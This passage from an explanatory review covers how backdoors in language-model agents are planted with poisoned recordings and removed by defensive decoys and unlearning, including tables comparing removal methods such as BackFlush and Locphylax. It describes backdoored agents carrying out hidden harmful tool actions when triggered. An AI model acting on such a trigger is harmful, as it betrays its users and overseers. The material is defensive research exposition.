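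The poisoned recordings also taught the agent to announce a trigger with a set phrase before acting, so Huang and colleagues could measure separately whether the agent recognised a trigger and whether it carried out the action. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor after they installed the defensive one but before any unlearning.

| Outcome | Response to the original trigger | Experiments |
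|---|---|---|
| Erased | Original action in under 5% of tests | 56 |
| Rerouted | Trigger still recognised, but original action in at most 5% of tests | 19 |
| Partial | Between the other outcomes | 10 |
| Persistent | Original action in at least half of tests | 15 |
| Not counted | The defensive backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The paper describes 115 experiments, but its percentages exclude 15 in which, according to the appendix, the defensive backdoor never worked. In the other 100, about 56% of the original backdoors were erased. The remaining 44 consisted of 19 rerouted, 10 partial and 15 persistent backdoors.

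"Erased" here means that the original action had almost stopped. Huang and colleagues did not report trying to revive these backdoors by retraining, so some may only have been suppressed.

### Rerouting

In the clearest cases of rerouting, the agent still responded to the original trigger, but training had replaced the attacker's action with the defender's. This resembles the first stage of Locphylax, in which Lin and colleagues deliberately trained the model to give the defender's answer to the attacker's trigger.

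The name fits some of the 19 cases better than others. In only eight did the original trigger set off the new action at least half the time, and the average rate was 42%. In many of the rest, the agent announced the trigger but usually took neither action. Huang and colleagues also found a few backdoors in the "erased" group whose triggers set off the new action without any announcement, so the figure of 56 somewhat overstates how many triggers had become harmless.

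Rerouting was dangerous in these experiments because the defensive backdoors used the same list of harmful actions as the original backdoors. A real defender would choose harmless actions.

When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original action never persisted. The new action replaced it at least half the time in six of ten rerouted pairs of the same type, compared with two of nine pairs of different types. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because triggers of the same type shared an announcement, so the new training overwrote what followed it. They found no feature other than trigger type that reliably predicted the outcome, and a defender who does not know the attacker's trigger cannot deliberately match its type.

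### Unlearning the defensive backdoor

The unlearning step removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. Huang and colleagues first trained the agent to ignore the defensive trigger and do the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In a second version, they trained it to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and continue with the task, and the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Relatively few of the backdoors in these 40 runs had fully persisted, so the combined result probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

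The agents that learned to decline no longer carried out the action, but they still announced the defensive trigger every time in the three models where the researchers measured this. They were trained to do exactly this, so the result shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but not that this usually happens.

The success of this step seems to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' finding that a decoy has to share the original backdoor's purpose, since the two backdoors in each agent called for different actions. But all of these backdoors followed the same pattern, in which the agent announced a trigger and then used a tool. They may have shared more internal workings than a backdoor that produces insults shares with one that disables refusals. An attacker's backdoor need not follow the defender's pattern, so the decoy might work less well outside the experiment.

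Removal had little effect on ordinary ability. The untreated model completed only 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks, depending on the set of tools, and the treated agents stayed in about that range. Persistence depended partly on the training data. Huang and colleagues rebuilt five of the most persistent backdoors using recordings from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of them. The 56% figure could therefore change considerably with another source of training data. All the experiments also used one model in one simulated environment.

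### Several backdoors at once

An attacker might install more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues trained two to four into the same agent, adding a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 backdoors (36%). Most of the additional backdoors that survived were rerouted or partly working rather than fully intact.

When the researchers unlearned only the defensive backdoor, the success rate of the original backdoors still fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, they assumed the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned it directly. This also removed 52 of 60 other backdoors (87%) in the same agents. Most of the failures involved one type of trigger, and at least one of the remaining backdoors still worked every time. Finding and unlearning one backdoor is therefore worthwhile, but it does not show that the model has no others.

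### Traces inside a cleaned agent

Huang and colleagues also examined an agent's layers after unlearning, using a technique that estimates which words each layer makes more likely. The agent behaved normally when given the original trigger, and words suited to its ordinary task dominated the last layers. But words related to the trigger were still among the ten strongest candidates in some intermediate layers.

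These traces are consistent with a backdoor that training has suppressed but not fully erased. They are weak evidence that anyone could revive it, because the researchers showed them in only one example and did not try to do so. Such traces can also be present when the backdoor is not acting. Before the cleaning, the same agent had trigger-related words in its intermediate layers when the input contained a harmless network address, and it did not misbehave.

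### BackFlush and its rivals

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) propose a variation that uses ordinary science questions, rather than a backdoor, as the extra material. They train the suspect model on these questions and other clean data, then make it unlearn the questions. They report that unknown backdoors disappear in the process.

One version uses gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the science questions instead of lowering it. The other rotates the model's internal representation of each question. If $h_0$ is the representation before unlearning and $h$ the current one, training minimises

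$$1-\cos(h,-h_0).$$

The rotation loss is 2 at the start, when $h=h_0$, and falls to 0 when $h$ points the opposite way. Because of these fixed limits, Rachapudi and colleagues expect it to disturb the rest of the model less than gradient ascent, whose loss can grow without limit. The rotation version also preserved watermarks, which are secret responses that owners add to a model to prove it is theirs. Most removal methods in the comparison destroyed the watermark, because it works much like a backdoor.

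The table shows the attack success rates that Rachapudi and colleagues measured after each treatment. The last column gives the models' perplexity on simple stories (lower is better).

| Method | How it works | Mistral | Llama | Qwen | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | 94% | 93% | 99% | 5.5–5.8 |
| Fine-Mixing | Mixes in clean weights, then fine-tunes | 28% | 27% | 35% | 10.3–16.1 |
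| Model-Merging | Combines several models | 20% | 25% | 27% | 13.1–15.2 |
| Information Conflicts | Merges in weights that conflict with the backdoor | 36% | 50% | 43% | 8.4–11.2 |
| W2SDefense | Trains the model to imitate a clean one | 44% | 60% | 50% | 10.2–11.6 |
| BEEAR | Trains against harmful internal changes | 30% | 33% | 30% | 10.0–11.3 |
| SANDE | Learns a substitute trigger and unlearns it | 47% | 49% | 57% | 9.2–13.1 |
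| Locphylax | Installs and unlearns decoys | 13% | 27% | 23% | 8.7–10.6 |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | Learns and unlearns science questions | 1% | 2% | 2% | 9.2–11.4 |
| BackFlush, rotation | Learns and unlearns science questions | 1% | 1% | 1% | 6.1–7.3 |

On these figures, BackFlush with rotation is best at both removing backdoors and preserving ability. But its developers ran the comparison, and new methods tend to do well in their developers' tests. When Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax on models from the same three families, it left attack success rates of 3% to 6%, compared with 13% to 27% in this comparison. The two groups used different backdoors and data, so both sets of results could be accurate, but neither reliably predicts how a method would do on someone else's model.

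The BackFlush paper also has inconsistencies. It describes experiments on Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion parameters, but the results table labels them as 8 and 7 billion. The attack success rate for Information Conflicts is about 25% in the text but 36% to 50% in the table. The comparison includes no model that received only the clean training, so it does not show how much the unlearning added. Rachapudi and colleagues also do not report trying to revive the backdoors. They present removal as needing no clean reference model, but the detection step before it compares the suspect model with a clean one.

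### Using a model that may still have a backdoor

Since nobody can certify that a backdoor is gone, a user should also limit the harm that a remaining one could do. Choosing a model with a known training history from a trusted publisher lowers the risk but does not remove it. An agent should have access only to the files, accounts and tools its task requires, because a hidden instruction to transfer money fails if the agent cannot reach a bank account. The surrounding software should require a person's approval for risky actions, such as making payments, deleting files or sending data outside the organisation. The model should not decide when to ask for approval, since a backdoor could make it skip the question. The agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments were told to finish every task without asking the user to confirm anything, so an enforced approval step could have blocked many of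 the harmful actions even with the backdoor intact. These precautions do less against a backdoor that makes the model give false answers or add subtle flaws to code, so a person has to check that work.
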